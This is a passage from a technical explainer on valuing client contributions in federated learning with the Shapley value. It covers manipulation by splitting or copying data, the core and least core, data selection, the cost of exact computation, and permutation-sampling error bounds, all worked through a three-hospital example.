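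The calculation uses only symmetry and efficiency, so any rule that satisfies both has the same weakness. The game does not record who owns each player. A client gains from using two names only if its data duplicate another client's. Otherwise, the two names split the credit it would have received under one.

A client can also split its dataset and register each piece as a separate player. *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning* (Qi and Zhu, 2024) studies this case, assuming that all records come from one distribution, so that a coalition's worth depends only on how many records it has, and each extra record adds less than the last. Suppose one batch of records is worth 0.50, two are worth 0.70 and three are worth 0.80. Client A has two batches and client B has one. As two players, A gets the average of 0.70 (joining first) and 0.30 (joining second), which is 0.50, and B gets 0.30.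 If A registers each batch separately, the three interchangeable players split the 0.80 equally, and A's total rises to 0.53. A gains because, as two players, it is more likely to have a batch early in the order, where a batch adds the most.

Qi and Zhu prove a similar result for an extended Shapley value in which clients also choose how many records to contribute. The splitting also slows training. Their upper bound on the number of communication rounds grows with (TK)^(3/4) when K clients join honestly, where T measures the length of training. Under Shapley payments, it grows with (T|m|)^(3/4), where |m| is the total number of records. For three hospitals with 10,000 records in total, the second expression is about 440 times the first. Because these are upper bounds, the ratio gives a sense of scale but doesn't predict the actual slowdown.

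One proposal is to credit clients with their leave-one-out scores. In the example, A gets 0.30 if it joins as one client and 0.20 if it splits, so it has no reason to split. But A and B together receive only 0.40 of the 0.80.

How much this matters depends on who can register. In a cross-silo federation the server knows every client, so a hospital cannot pose as 5,000 institutions. But Qi and Zhu argue that bans on multiple accounts, such as the one on the data-science competition site Kaggle, are hard to enforce in large, distributed settings. Even without deception, a hospital group with five sites could reasonably join as one client or as five, and its pay would depend on the choice.

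Several proposals make copying unprofitable:

- *A Marketplace for Data* defines robustness to replication, meaning that copies may raise a seller's total payment by at most a small amount, and gets there by reducing the Shapley values of sellers whose data are similar. But two hospitals that honestly treat similar patients lose money too.
- *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lowers the weights in the Shapley formula instead. The resulting Robust Shapley value keeps symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but can pay out less than the total. As a rule of thumb, rules that put more weight on medium-sized and large coalitions resist copying better. (The Banzhaf value is also robust to replication.)
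- *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market in which no party ever receives the data, so nobody can resell them. Federated learning has the same advantage, which leaves clients only their own data to copy.

Chen and colleagues describe a fix that changes the utility itself, for federations without a test set. Volume, a utility that needs no test set, measures how widely a coalition's records spread over their features. It is the square root of the determinant of XᵀX, where X is the table of records. Listing every record twice multiplies the volume by 2^(d/2) for d features, or 128 for 14 features. A variant, RobustVolume, groups nearby records into cubes and limits how much the records in each cube can add. This stops a client from padding its dataset with copies, but not from registering twice. The 0.53 above came from a utility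 that already ignored copies.

### The value of what, measured how?

*Hierarchically Fair Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the same clients had clearly different Shapley values under four learning algorithms. One client had the highest value with a nearest-neighbour classifier but a relatively smaller one with a decision tree. The paper concludes that the Shapley value is unsuitable for federated learning. That seems too strong, because a federation trains one model with one algorithm and wants to pay clients for their contributions to that model.

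The choice of test set is harder to settle. Shen and colleagues found that noise in the test inputs shrinks Shapley values towards zero, which they attribute to changes in which training examples are nearest to each test case. For test cases near the boundary between two classes, the noise mostly makes positive and negative contributions cancel, so the values bunch together. For the other cases, it mostly reduces the number of training examples with a positive value. They correct for this by stretching the scores from each group back to their spread on a clean test set, then shifting them until the same fraction is positive. The corrected distributions came close to the clean ones on artificial data and six real datasets. However, the correction needs a clean test set, and a federation that has one could use it to compute the values directly.

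Accuracy is also not the only thing a federation may care about. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored clients on four properties of the joint model:

- accuracy;
- fairness, the similarity of the rates at which the model gives a certain prediction to two groups of people;
- reliability, how seldom random noise in the input changes the prediction;
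- resilience, how seldom a deliberate attack on the input turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Pejo simulated 4 and 20 clients on census records, small photographs and film reviews, approximated the Shapley value with GTG-Shapley, and compared each ranking of clients with the ranking by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. He reports that, with few exceptions, the correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1, and concludes that the four properties are largely independent.

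This holds for 20 clients, where no correlation exceeded 0.08. With 4 clients, 11 of the 16 correlations were above 0.1 in absolute value, and the strongest was −0.39, for resilience on the photographs with non-IID data. The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, partly because 20 IID clients barely differ, so their order is mostly chance. Pejo also notes that most scores varied a lot, and noisy scores correlate poorly even when the true values agree. Still, some clients clearly improved fairness or resilience while lowering accuracy, so a federation that pays for accuracy alone would underpay them.

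If the hospitals define utility as 0.7 times accuracy plus 0.3 times fairness, additivity lets them compute each client's Shapley values for accuracy and fairness separately and combine them with the same weights, but the hospitals still have to agree on those weights.

### Could some clients do better by leaving?

Client 2 gains 0.60 alone, and the Shapley value gives it 0.32. None of the axioms requires that a client, or a group of clients, receive at least what it could achieve without the others. The game-theory concept that does require this is the core, the set of payments x that divide the whole worth and leave no coalition short:

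$$\sum_{i\in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S)\ \text{for all } S\subseteq N$$

The core can be empty. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) gives the standard test, the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The test finds the smallest total payoff that satisfies every coalition, without capping that total at v(N). The core is non-empty only if this total is no more than v(N). For the three hospitals, the payoffs with the smallest total are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50. They sum to 1.50, but v(N) is only 0.86, so the core is empty.

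The Shapley value lies in the core if the game is convex, meaning that a client's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. This could happen if no hospital had enough cases of a rare disease to train a useful model until several joined. Usually the hospitals' data overlap, so each hospital adds less to a larger coalition. The gains the hospitals would make alone then add up to more than their joint gain, as they do here, so the core is empty.

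The least core is the set of payments that make the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, which here is 0.27. Client 2 gets 0.33, and clients 1 and 3 divide the other 0.53, with client 1 getting anything from 0.13 to 0.30. The Shapley value is just outside the least core because its largest shortfall, client 2's, is 0.28. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) shows that the Shapley value is in the least core whenever players interact only in pairs. It misses narrowly in this example because the only interaction beyond pairs is the weight of 0.06 on the full coalition.

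A shortfall in accuracy is also a weak reason to leave, because sharing the joint model doesn't use it up. Client 2 can leave with a model that scores 0.70, or stay and use one that scores 0.96, whatever it is paid. The core becomes a serious test when the hospitals divide money. With the buyer who needs an accuracy of 0.85, clients 1 and 3 get about €83,300 between them under the Shapley value, but they could drop client 2 and share the full €100,000. The only division in the core of this game gives everything to client 3. That division is stable, but clients 1 and 2 would probably consider it unfair, since client 3 can't sell anything without one of them.

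Yan and Procaccia, in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, argue that machine learning researchers settled on the Shapley value too quickly, and they prove that the least core can be approximated to any desired accuracy. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated their data valuation experiments and found the approximate least core sensitive to important characteristics of the learning problem and therefore hard to apply. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) found that using the core to select training data gave better results than using the Shapley value in certain cases, but did not establish when to prefer each.

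### The highest-scoring datasets need not make the best training set

A federation that can use only five of its ten clients might keep the five with the highest Shapley values. Researchers have often chosen training data this way, with mixed results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the utility function can be anything at all, no method that uses only the Shapley values can beat a coin toss in the worst case at telling which of two datasets has the higher utility. They measure a method by adding its worst-case probability of a right answer when the first dataset is at least as good to its worst-case probability when the second is better. A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no method based on Shapley values alone can exceed that. With n clients there are 2ⁿ − 1 utilities but only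 n Shapley values, so very different utility functions produce the same values.

Their example has three clients and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In one federation, each client has data from a different source, so each adds 1/3 to the value of any coalition it joins. In another, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and client 3 has data from C. Clients 1 and 2 split the credit for the 2/3 that A and B contribute, so all three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both federations. Any pair of clients in the first federation has a value of 2/3. In the second, clients 1 and 2 together also have a value of 2/3, but either of them with client 3 has a value of 1.

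The theorem describes the worst case over all utility functions, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, although the example is quite realistic. It also assumes that the person choosing clients sees only the scores. A small federation that has computed exact Shapley values already knows the utility of every coalition, so it can look up the best five clients directly.

Selection by Shapley value does work for some utilities. Wang and colleagues show that it finds the best k datasets, for every k, if the utility has the form

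$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each dataset has a fixed weight $w_i$ and f is an increasing function. They call these monotonically transformed modular functions. The reason is simple. If client j has a larger weight than client i, replacing i with j never lowers the utility of any coalition, so j's Shapley value is at least as high, and the clients with the largest weights also form the best coalition. The function f can flatten out, so diminishing returns are allowed. What the form excludes is clients who complement some partners better than others.

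The three hospitals are outside this class. Client 2 does better alone than client 3, so it would need the larger weight, but client 1 reaches 0.90 with client 3 and only 0.80 with client 2. Clients 2 and 3 still have the two highest Shapley values and are tied for the best pair at 0.90, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A second favourable case is a mixture of good and bad data. If replacing a bad dataset with a good one never lowers the utility, every good dataset ranks at least as high as every bad one. Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, treating individual examples as the datasets and deliberately mislabelling some of them. On clean data, choosing by Shapley value did slightly better or worse than choosing at random. With many wrong labels, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. They also suggest fitting a function of the form above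 to the utilities already measured, since a poor fit warns that selection by Shapley value may work badly. In their experiments, better fits went with better selections, but only between versions of the same dataset.

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), a workshop submission, shows that selecting the datasets with the highest Shapley values can fail even when the utility has diminishing returns, because some datasets may be duplicates. Suppose there are four groups of three identical datasets. One copy from the first group adds 0.28 to the utility, one copy from any other group adds 0.24, and further copies add nothing. Each dataset in the first group has a Shapley value of 0.28/3, or about 0.093, against 0.08 for the rest. The top three are therefore copies of the same data, with a combined utility of 0.28, while three datasets from different groups could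 reach 0.76.

The paper also proves guarantees that depend on the curvature κ. In a game with diminishing returns where more data never hurt, each dataset adds at least 1 − κ times as much when it joins last as it adds alone. The top k datasets by Shapley value then reach at least 1 − e^(−(1−κ)²) of the best possible utility, and the top k by leave-one-out reach at least 1 − e^(−(1−κ)). For the three hospitals, client 2 adds 0.60 alone but 0.06 when it joins last, so κ = 0.9 and the guarantees are only about 1% for Shapley and 10% for leave-one-out.

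The paper recommends removing near-duplicates first and valuing clusters of data or whole clients instead of single points, since larger units usually overlap less. Whole clients can still overlap a lot, as the hospitals do. Greedy selection is a better way to choose clients. It repeatedly adds whichever client improves the current coalition most. If returns diminish and more data never hurts, it reaches at least 63% of the best utility, and choosing five clients out of ten takes only 40 utility evaluations.

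### What the alternatives give up

Every alternative rule drops at least one axiom, so none of this shows that another rule is better overall. Leave-one-out payments and the Robust Shapley value discourage splitting or copying, but they drop efficiency, so some of the money stays undistributed. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the least core keeps efficiency and the null player axiom but drops symmetry and additivity. The range of 0.13 to 0.30 for client 1 shows how two identical clients could be paid differently. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) also describes the least core as the result of relaxing additivity. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) measures contributions as ratios instead of differences, to bring rewards closer to proportional fairness. Ratios don't add up across test sets, so this rule also drops additivity.

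Which axiom to drop depends on the federation. In an open market where anyone can register under any number of names, efficiency is probably the axiom to drop, since keeping it along with symmetry encourages participants to register fake clients. A dozen hospitals that know each other have much less reason to drop it, because they can check who is registering, they all use the joint model, and a hospital that receives less than its share of the money will want to know where the rest went.

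## Why is exact computation infeasible, and when can it still be done?

Suppose a dozen hospitals use the Shapley value to divide credit for a shared model. The arithmetic is easy for a computer, but the formula uses the utility of every coalition of hospitals, and to measure each utility the server needs a model trained by only that coalition.

### Counting the training runs

Each client is either in a coalition or out of it, so n clients form 2ⁿ coalitions. Wei and colleagues put the total computation time on the order of 2ⁿτ, where τ is the time needed to train and test one federated model. Exact computation gives the retraining value, which is the Shapley value when each coalition's model is trained from scratch. Researchers usually treat it as the ground truth when they check faster methods.

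| Clients | Coalitions | Joining orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

Two coalitions need no extra training, because the empty coalition uses the untrained model and the federation trains the full coalition's model anyway. The remaining coalitions require six additional runs for three hospitals and 1,022 for ten. Each client belongs to half of all coalitions, so each of the ten hospitals would have to take part in 512 training runs to assign credit for one of them.

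### Ten clients need 1,024 models, not 3.6 million

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* states that ten clients would require 10! = 3,628,800 retrainings, and *FedSV* (2025) also puts the exact calculation on the order of N!. Both figures count joining orders, but different orders pass through the same coalitions. In the example with three hospitals, each of the six orders passes through four coalitions, from the empty one to the full one. That makes 24 utilities, but they belong to only eight different coalitions. A server that stores each utility therefore trains each coalition at most once.

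*A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the order of data sources during training can be ignored. One can evaluate all 2ⁿ coalitions or average over all orders, as *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* describes.

Wei and colleagues compared the two ways of computing the value for ten clients. Going through the coalitions took 95,985 seconds, a little over a day. For summing over the orders, they report 6.8 billion seconds, about 215 years, which must be an extrapolation. The second figure is about 70,800 times the first, almost exactly the ratio expected if the server stores nothing and trains two models afresh for each of the ten marginal contributions in every order.

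The slip makes no practical difference with 100 clients, since either number is too large to be feasible, but with ten it makes a feasible calculation look infeasible. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* itself benchmarks its scores against the exact Shapley values of ten clients, who trained a network with 21,840 parameters.

### Why no shortcut works for every utility

A clever method might seem able to skip some of the 1,024 coalitions and still get the exact answer. It cannot do so if it knows nothing about the utility except the numbers it has asked for. Every coalition enters every client's formula with a weight other than zero. If the utility of one coalition T rises by δ and all the others stay the same, client i's Shapley value changes by

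$$\Delta\phi_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(|T|-1)!\,(n-|T|)!}{n!}\,\delta & \text{if } i\in T\\[2ex] -\dfrac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\delta & \text{if } i\notin T \end{cases}$$

Suppose that, in the three-hospital example, the server has trained every model except the one for clients 1 and 2 together. If that model's accuracy is 0.80, the Shapley values of clients 1, 2 and 3 are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32. If it is 0.86, they are 0.23, 0.33 and 0.30. The seven known utilities are the same in both cases, so the Shapley values cannot be calculated from them alone.

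Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues derive formal limits from this sensitivity in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*. They assume that an algorithm can learn about a game only by asking for the worth of one coalition at a time, which is also how a server learns about a federation. Their limits apply to the number of questions rather than calculation time, so they don't depend on unproved conjectures about computing.

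One of their results concerns monotone games, in which adding a player never lowers the worth. This matters because Wei and colleagues suggest that clients might be easier to value than players in general, since model accuracy is usually monotone. Liben-Nowell and colleagues construct a game in which player i adds nothing to any coalition, with one possible exception among the coalitions that contain exactly half of the players. With 20 players, the exception could be any of 92,378 coalitions, and an algorithm that misses it cannot determine whether player i's value is zero.

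If the exception exists, though, player i's value is only about one two-millionth of the total worth, too little for a hospital to notice in its pay. Missing a single coalition of five among ten clients also has little effect. Even if that coalition's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, it would change each client's value by at most 1/1,260, or about 0.0008. The error may not be this small when hundreds of coalitions are skipped, but the argument rules out exact shortcuts much more firmly than it rules out good estimates.

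It is more realistic to ask an approximation for a small absolute error than for accuracy within a constant factor. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) compares a utility that is zero for all coalitions with one that is zero for all but a single coalition. The Shapley values are all zero in the first case, but the members of the exceptional coalition have nonzero values in the second. Any method guaranteed to be accurate within a constant factor must therefore find that coalition, while a method guaranteed only to have a small absolute error need not.

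### Easy games and hard games

In practice, we often know something about the game. *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) studies how hard the Shapley value is to compute when a short description determines the utility of every coalition. The description has to be short because running time is measured relative to the size of the input. If the input were a list of all 2ⁿ utilities, an algorithm that worked through the whole list would count as fast.

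Their first example is a network of cities linked by highways that each have a known income. A coalition earns the income of the highways between its members. By symmetry, the two cities that a highway connects split its income equally. A city's Shapley value is therefore half the total income of its highways, and computing the values for all n cities takes about n² steps.

The three hospitals are close to being such a game if we also count what each achieves alone, because their only interaction beyond pairs is the weight of 0.06 on the full coalition. If ten clients interacted only in pairs, computing their exact Shapley values would take the utilities of 56 coalitions (the empty one, the ten single clients and the 45 pairs) instead of 1,024. But a federation can't know that its clients interact only in pairs without training some larger coalitions.

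The second example is a weighted majority game, such as Serrano's parliament, where a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. A list of n weights describes the whole game, but Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing its Shapley value is #P-complete.

The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) gives the standard example, counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. No known method solves such a problem in time that always stays within a fixed power of the input size.

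The hardness proof reduces a counting problem to computing a Shapley value in a voting game. Suppose four parties have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we want to count the groups whose combined weight is exactly 5. Add a fifth party of weight 1, which brings the total to 11, so that a majority needs at least 6. The new party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when the parties that joined before it have a combined weight of exactly 5. Two groups do, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and each contributes 1/30 to the new party's Shapley value, which is therefore 1/15. A fast way to compute that value would also give a fast way to count the groups, and with many parties this counting problem is as hard as any in #P.

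### Why this does not settle the matter for clients

Jia and colleagues cite #P-completeness as a reason why the Shapley value of data is hard to compute, but the theorem concerns weighted majority games. Its proof relies on a worth that jumps from 0 to 1 when a coalition gains a single unit of weight, whereas Wei and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy usually rises more gradually as clients join. A federation can still create such a jump, for example when a buyer pays only for an accuracy of at least 0.85, which turns a smooth utility into something like a majority game.

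Smoothness does not make the exact Shapley value easy to compute either. It helps a server guess utilities it has not measured, but the result is only an estimate. For neural networks, no known formula predicts a coalition's accuracy without training its model, so the server faces the problem Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe, where a single unmeasured utility can change the exact value.

Jia and colleagues found that hardly any calculation is needed when a learning algorithm is uniformly stable, meaning that changing one training example barely affects its predictions. In that case, dividing the total equally comes close to the Shapley value. They concede that stability is difficult to prove for deep neural networks. Their result also applies to single data points, and removing a whole hospital's data is a much larger change than removing one patient's.

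### Nearest neighbours, where the exact value is cheap

The best-known exception is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no training phase and classifies each test case from its K nearest neighbours. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, showed how to compute the exact Shapley values of all N training points in about N log N steps. They ran their methods on datasets of up to ten million points, far too many to evaluate all 2ᴺ subsets.

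The simplest case is K = 1, where the utility of a set of points is 1 if its member nearest to the test case has the right label and 0 otherwise. Sort the points by distance and compare point i with the next one, i + 1. Replacing one with the other matters only if none of the i − 1 nearer points is present, and with the weights of the Shapley formula the probability of that is 1/i. So

$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{i}$$

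where $c_i$ is 1 if point i has the right label and 0 if it does not. The farthest point matters only if it joins first, so its value is $c_N/N$. Suppose there are three points, and the nearest and farthest have the right label while the middle one does not. The farthest gets 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These add up to 1, the utility of all three. Most of the work is sorting the points, after which each value takes one step.

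*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) calls nearest-neighbour models the only commonly used kind of model for which an efficient exact method is known. Small changes to the model can make that method unusable. When nearer neighbours count for more and the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the best exact method used to take about Nᴷ steps for N training points and K neighbours. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, reduced this to time roughly proportional to N, provided that the weights take a limited number of levels and the loss is the squared error. With K = 5, their algorithm valued 100,000 training points for one test case in 8.5 seconds.

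Lyu and Peng proved that the same task is #P-hard (at least as hard as every problem in #P) for the absolute error, even when all neighbours count equally. Their proof lets K grow with the number of points. Exact computation can therefore be hard for an ordinary learning utility, not only in voting games.

The method is less useful to a federation than these figures suggest, because each client contributes a whole dataset. Jia, Dao and colleagues give a running time of the order of Mᴷ for M contributors who each hold many points. With ten clients and K = 5, that is about 100,000 steps, more than the 1,024 coalitions to enumerate. The method becomes useful with more clients. For 100 clients it takes about 10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ coalitions. It also values data for a nearest-neighbour model, whereas most federations train other models.

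### How long enumeration takes

Wei and colleagues measured the time that exact enumeration takes on two public datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, which they divided among clients by writer, and Adult contains census records, which they divided by occupation. The figures include training and testing every coalition's model, in seconds:

| Data and model | 3 clients | 6 clients | 10 clients |
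|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, multi-layer perceptron | 842 | 6,496 | 95,985 |
| FEMNIST, convolutional network | 372 | 2,783 | 40,134 |
| Adult, multi-layer perceptron | 164 | 2,820 | 28,983 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 6.5 | 96 | 2,256 |

A multi-layer perceptron is a basic neural network, a convolutional network is a type suited to images, and XGBoost builds a collection of decision trees. The times in the first row are 14 minutes for 3 clients, 1.8 hours for 6 and 26.7 hours for 10. Dividing by the number of coalitions gives 105, 102 and 94 seconds per model. The time per model hardly changes, so nearly all of the growth comes from the number of coalitions doubling with each added client. At 94 seconds per model, 12 clients would take four and a half days, 15 clients five weeks and 20 clients about three years.

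Wei and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. They simulated all the clients on one machine with a single graphics card, so no update had to travel between hospitals, and their models were small. If one training run takes an hour, five clients need 32 hours and ten need 1,024 hours, or about six weeks. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel, but a thousand times more computing power allows only about ten more clients in the same time. Real hospitals would also each have to supply computing power for the half of the runs that include them.

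Enumerating every coalition also weakens privacy, because some coalitions have only one client and secure aggregation cannot hide a client's update when there are no others to add to it.

Enumeration therefore makes sense for federations of roughly ten clients or fewer whose models train in seconds or minutes. That is the lower end of the cross-silo range of 2 to 100 clients. If a model takes a day to train, enumeration would take a month even with five clients, so an estimate is the better choice.

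A federation that can compute the complete list of utilities can use it for more than the Shapley value. Any client can check the arithmetic, and the same numbers give the leave-one-out scores, the Banzhaf values and the core without another training run. If one of ten hospitals withdraws, the server can compute the values for the remaining nine from the 512 coalitions that never included it, but adding an eleventh hospital requires training 1,024 more models.

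### Exact for one set of training runs

Enumeration gives Shapley values that are exact only for the utilities the server measured. A number called the seed determines a neural network's random initial parameters and, usually, the random order of its training examples. If the server retrains the same coalition with a different seed, it gets a slightly different accuracy and so slightly different Shapley values.

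The formula averages over many runs, which dampens this noise. If the accuracy of every coalition varies independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, then with ten clients each Shapley value varies with a standard deviation of about 0.002. If the ten share a gain of 0.86, the average value is 0.086, so the noise is about 2.5% of a typical score. That is enough to reorder clients whose data are about equally useful, and two hospitals with identical records will usually end up with slightly different scores. The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent this, because the two are no longer interchangeable in the measured utilities.

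The server could train a model for every coalition with each of five seeds and average the accuracies. That would reduce the noise by a factor of about 2.2 but raise the number of models for ten clients from 1,024 to 5,120. Using the same seed for every coalition requires no extra training and makes the scores reproducible, but a different seed would still give different scores.

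## How does sampling random joining orders estimate the value?

Evaluating every coalition of twenty hospitals requires training more than a million models. But the Shapley value is an average over joining orders, and a random sample is often enough to estimate an average. Permutation sampling draws some joining orders at random and averages each hospital's marginal contribution over them. It works with any kind of model (it is model-agnostic) because it uses only the coalitions' utilities.

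### The algorithm

1. Draw a joining order at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start from the untrained model, add the clients one at a time in that order, and obtain the utility of each coalition on the way.
3. Credit each client with the change in utility at the moment it joined.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each client's credits.

If the drawn orders are $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, client i's estimate is

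$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[U(P_i^{\pi_t}\cup\{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi_t})\Big]$$

Suppose the server draws two orders for the three hospitals, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 receive credits of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 in the first order and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.16 in the second. Averaging these gives estimates of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.16, while the true values are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32. Hospital 3's estimate is half its true value because it joined last in both orders.

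The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the samples the server might draw. Every joining order is equally likely, so a client's expected credit from one draw is its average credit over all n! orders, which is the Shapley value by definition. Averaging m draws doesn't change that expectation.

The estimates above add up to 0.86, as the true values do, because the credits in every order sum to that total. Efficiency therefore holds for a sample of any size. The null player axiom also holds, and so does additivity if the server uses the same orders for both test sets. Symmetry holds only on average, because if two hospitals have identical data, the one that happens to come earlier more often in the sample usually scores higher.

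Adding n clients one at a time forms n − 1 coalitions between the empty and the full one. Each coalition not already evaluated requires a complete federated training run by its members, so an order of ten clients needs up to nine runs. Lin and colleagues calculate the total time as the number of utility computations times the average time for one. Sampling orders reduces only the number of computations.

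Storing each coalition's utility avoids repeating some of these runs, as *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out. With ten clients, twenty orders contain 180 partial coalitions, about 145 of them distinct on average. A hundred orders contain 900, but only about 480 distinct ones.

### From the electoral college to training data

In 1960 Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random orders to estimate each state's power in the electoral college, the body that elects the US president. Their RAND report, *Values of Large Games, IV*, treats the college as a weighted majority game. With about fifty players, the game has some 10¹⁵ coalitions, too many to enumerate. In *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962), they solved a 51-player version exactly and confirmed that the system favours the larger states.

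Liben-Nowell and colleagues note that the 1960 memorandum gave no formal analysis of the sampling error. Later work on the same algorithm found that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Rozemberczki and colleagues credit Castro, Gómez and Tejada with extending the method to cooperative games in general, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009).

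The number of sampled orders matters far more in federated learning than it did for Mann and Shapley, because evaluating a coalition means training a model instead of just adding up votes, as they did.

### How many orders the Hoeffding bound requires

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derive a number from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray when every draw lies in a known range. If a client's marginal contributions lie in an interval of width w, then

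$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{w^2}\right)$$

Suppose all marginal contributions lie between −r and r, so that w = 2r. The probability that at least one of the n estimates misses by ε or more is at most n times the probability for one client. Setting that total to δ and solving for m gives

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

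Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, and r = 1. For ten clients, an error of at most ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the formula gives 800 × ln 400, or about 4,800 orders. These orders require about 48,000 utility evaluations if no results are reused, while enumerating every coalition requires 1,024. A sample that large would almost certainly include every coalition, so the server could then compute the exact value.

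The number of orders to sample grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas the number of coalitions doubles with each added client. At this precision, sampling takes fewer evaluations than exact computation once there are at least 17 clients. With 17, it takes about 89,000 evaluations, compared with 131,000 to evaluate every coalition.

An error of 0.05 is too large to be useful when ten clients share a total of 0.86, an average of 0.086 each. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the number of orders by 25, to about 120,000, and sampling then takes less computation than enumeration only when there are at least 22 clients. Jia and colleagues set a stricter target by requiring the length of the whole vector of errors to stay below ε, which multiplies the number of orders by n, the number of clients.

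The number of orders needed grows with the square of the range of the marginal contributions. If extra data never lower accuracy, marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, and a quarter as many orders are enough. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) used the bound of Maleki and colleagues to divide credit in Italy's national research assessment, where the marginal contributions had a fairly limited range, and got within 5% of the correct values in a matter of hours.

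### Real marginal contributions vary much less

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which a client raises accuracy by 1 in half of the orders and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so that its marginal contributions have a variance of 1. In the three-hospital example, client 2's marginal contributions lie between 0.06 and 0.60 and have a variance of 0.049.

If the variance σ² is known, Maleki and colleagues show that Chebyshev's inequality gives a second bound for one client:

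$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With client 2's variance and ε = δ = 0.05, the Chebyshev bound is 391 orders, compared with 2,952 from Hoeffding's inequality for a single client. This advantage shrinks when the guarantee has to cover every client. With ten clients of the same variance, each needs δ = 0.005, which raises the Chebyshev bound to about 3,900 orders.

Castro and colleagues instead used the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. With client 2's variance, this method requires only about 75 orders. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem is exact only as the number of orders goes to infinity, and that nobody can quantify the error for a finite number without knowing how the contributions are distributed.

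Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, checked the normal approximation on artificial games with four and ten players. The spread it predicted closely matched the spread they observed over 1,000 repeated samples. But their smallest samples had 256 draws, and a federation that trains a model for each new coalition may only be able to make twenty.

The variance is small mainly because each client adds less to a larger coalition. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for utilities that change smoothly with the mix of data, when the other data owners are drawn at random from one population. A dataset's marginal contribution to a coalition of size k is then roughly proportional to 1/k, and its Shapley value shrinks like log(n)/n as the number of owners, n, grows.

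Their result also shows why a fixed absolute error is a poor target for a large federation. An error of 0.01 is moderate when ten clients share a total of 0.86, since the average score is 0.086. If a hundred clients share the same total, the average score is 0.0086, which is smaller than the error.

Suppose the k-th client to join always adds an amount proportional to 1/k. The normal approximation then gives the number of orders after which one client's estimate has a 95% chance of being within 10% of its true value:

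| Clients | Orders | Different partial coalitions to train | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | about 835 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 563 | about 8,500 | 1,048,574 |
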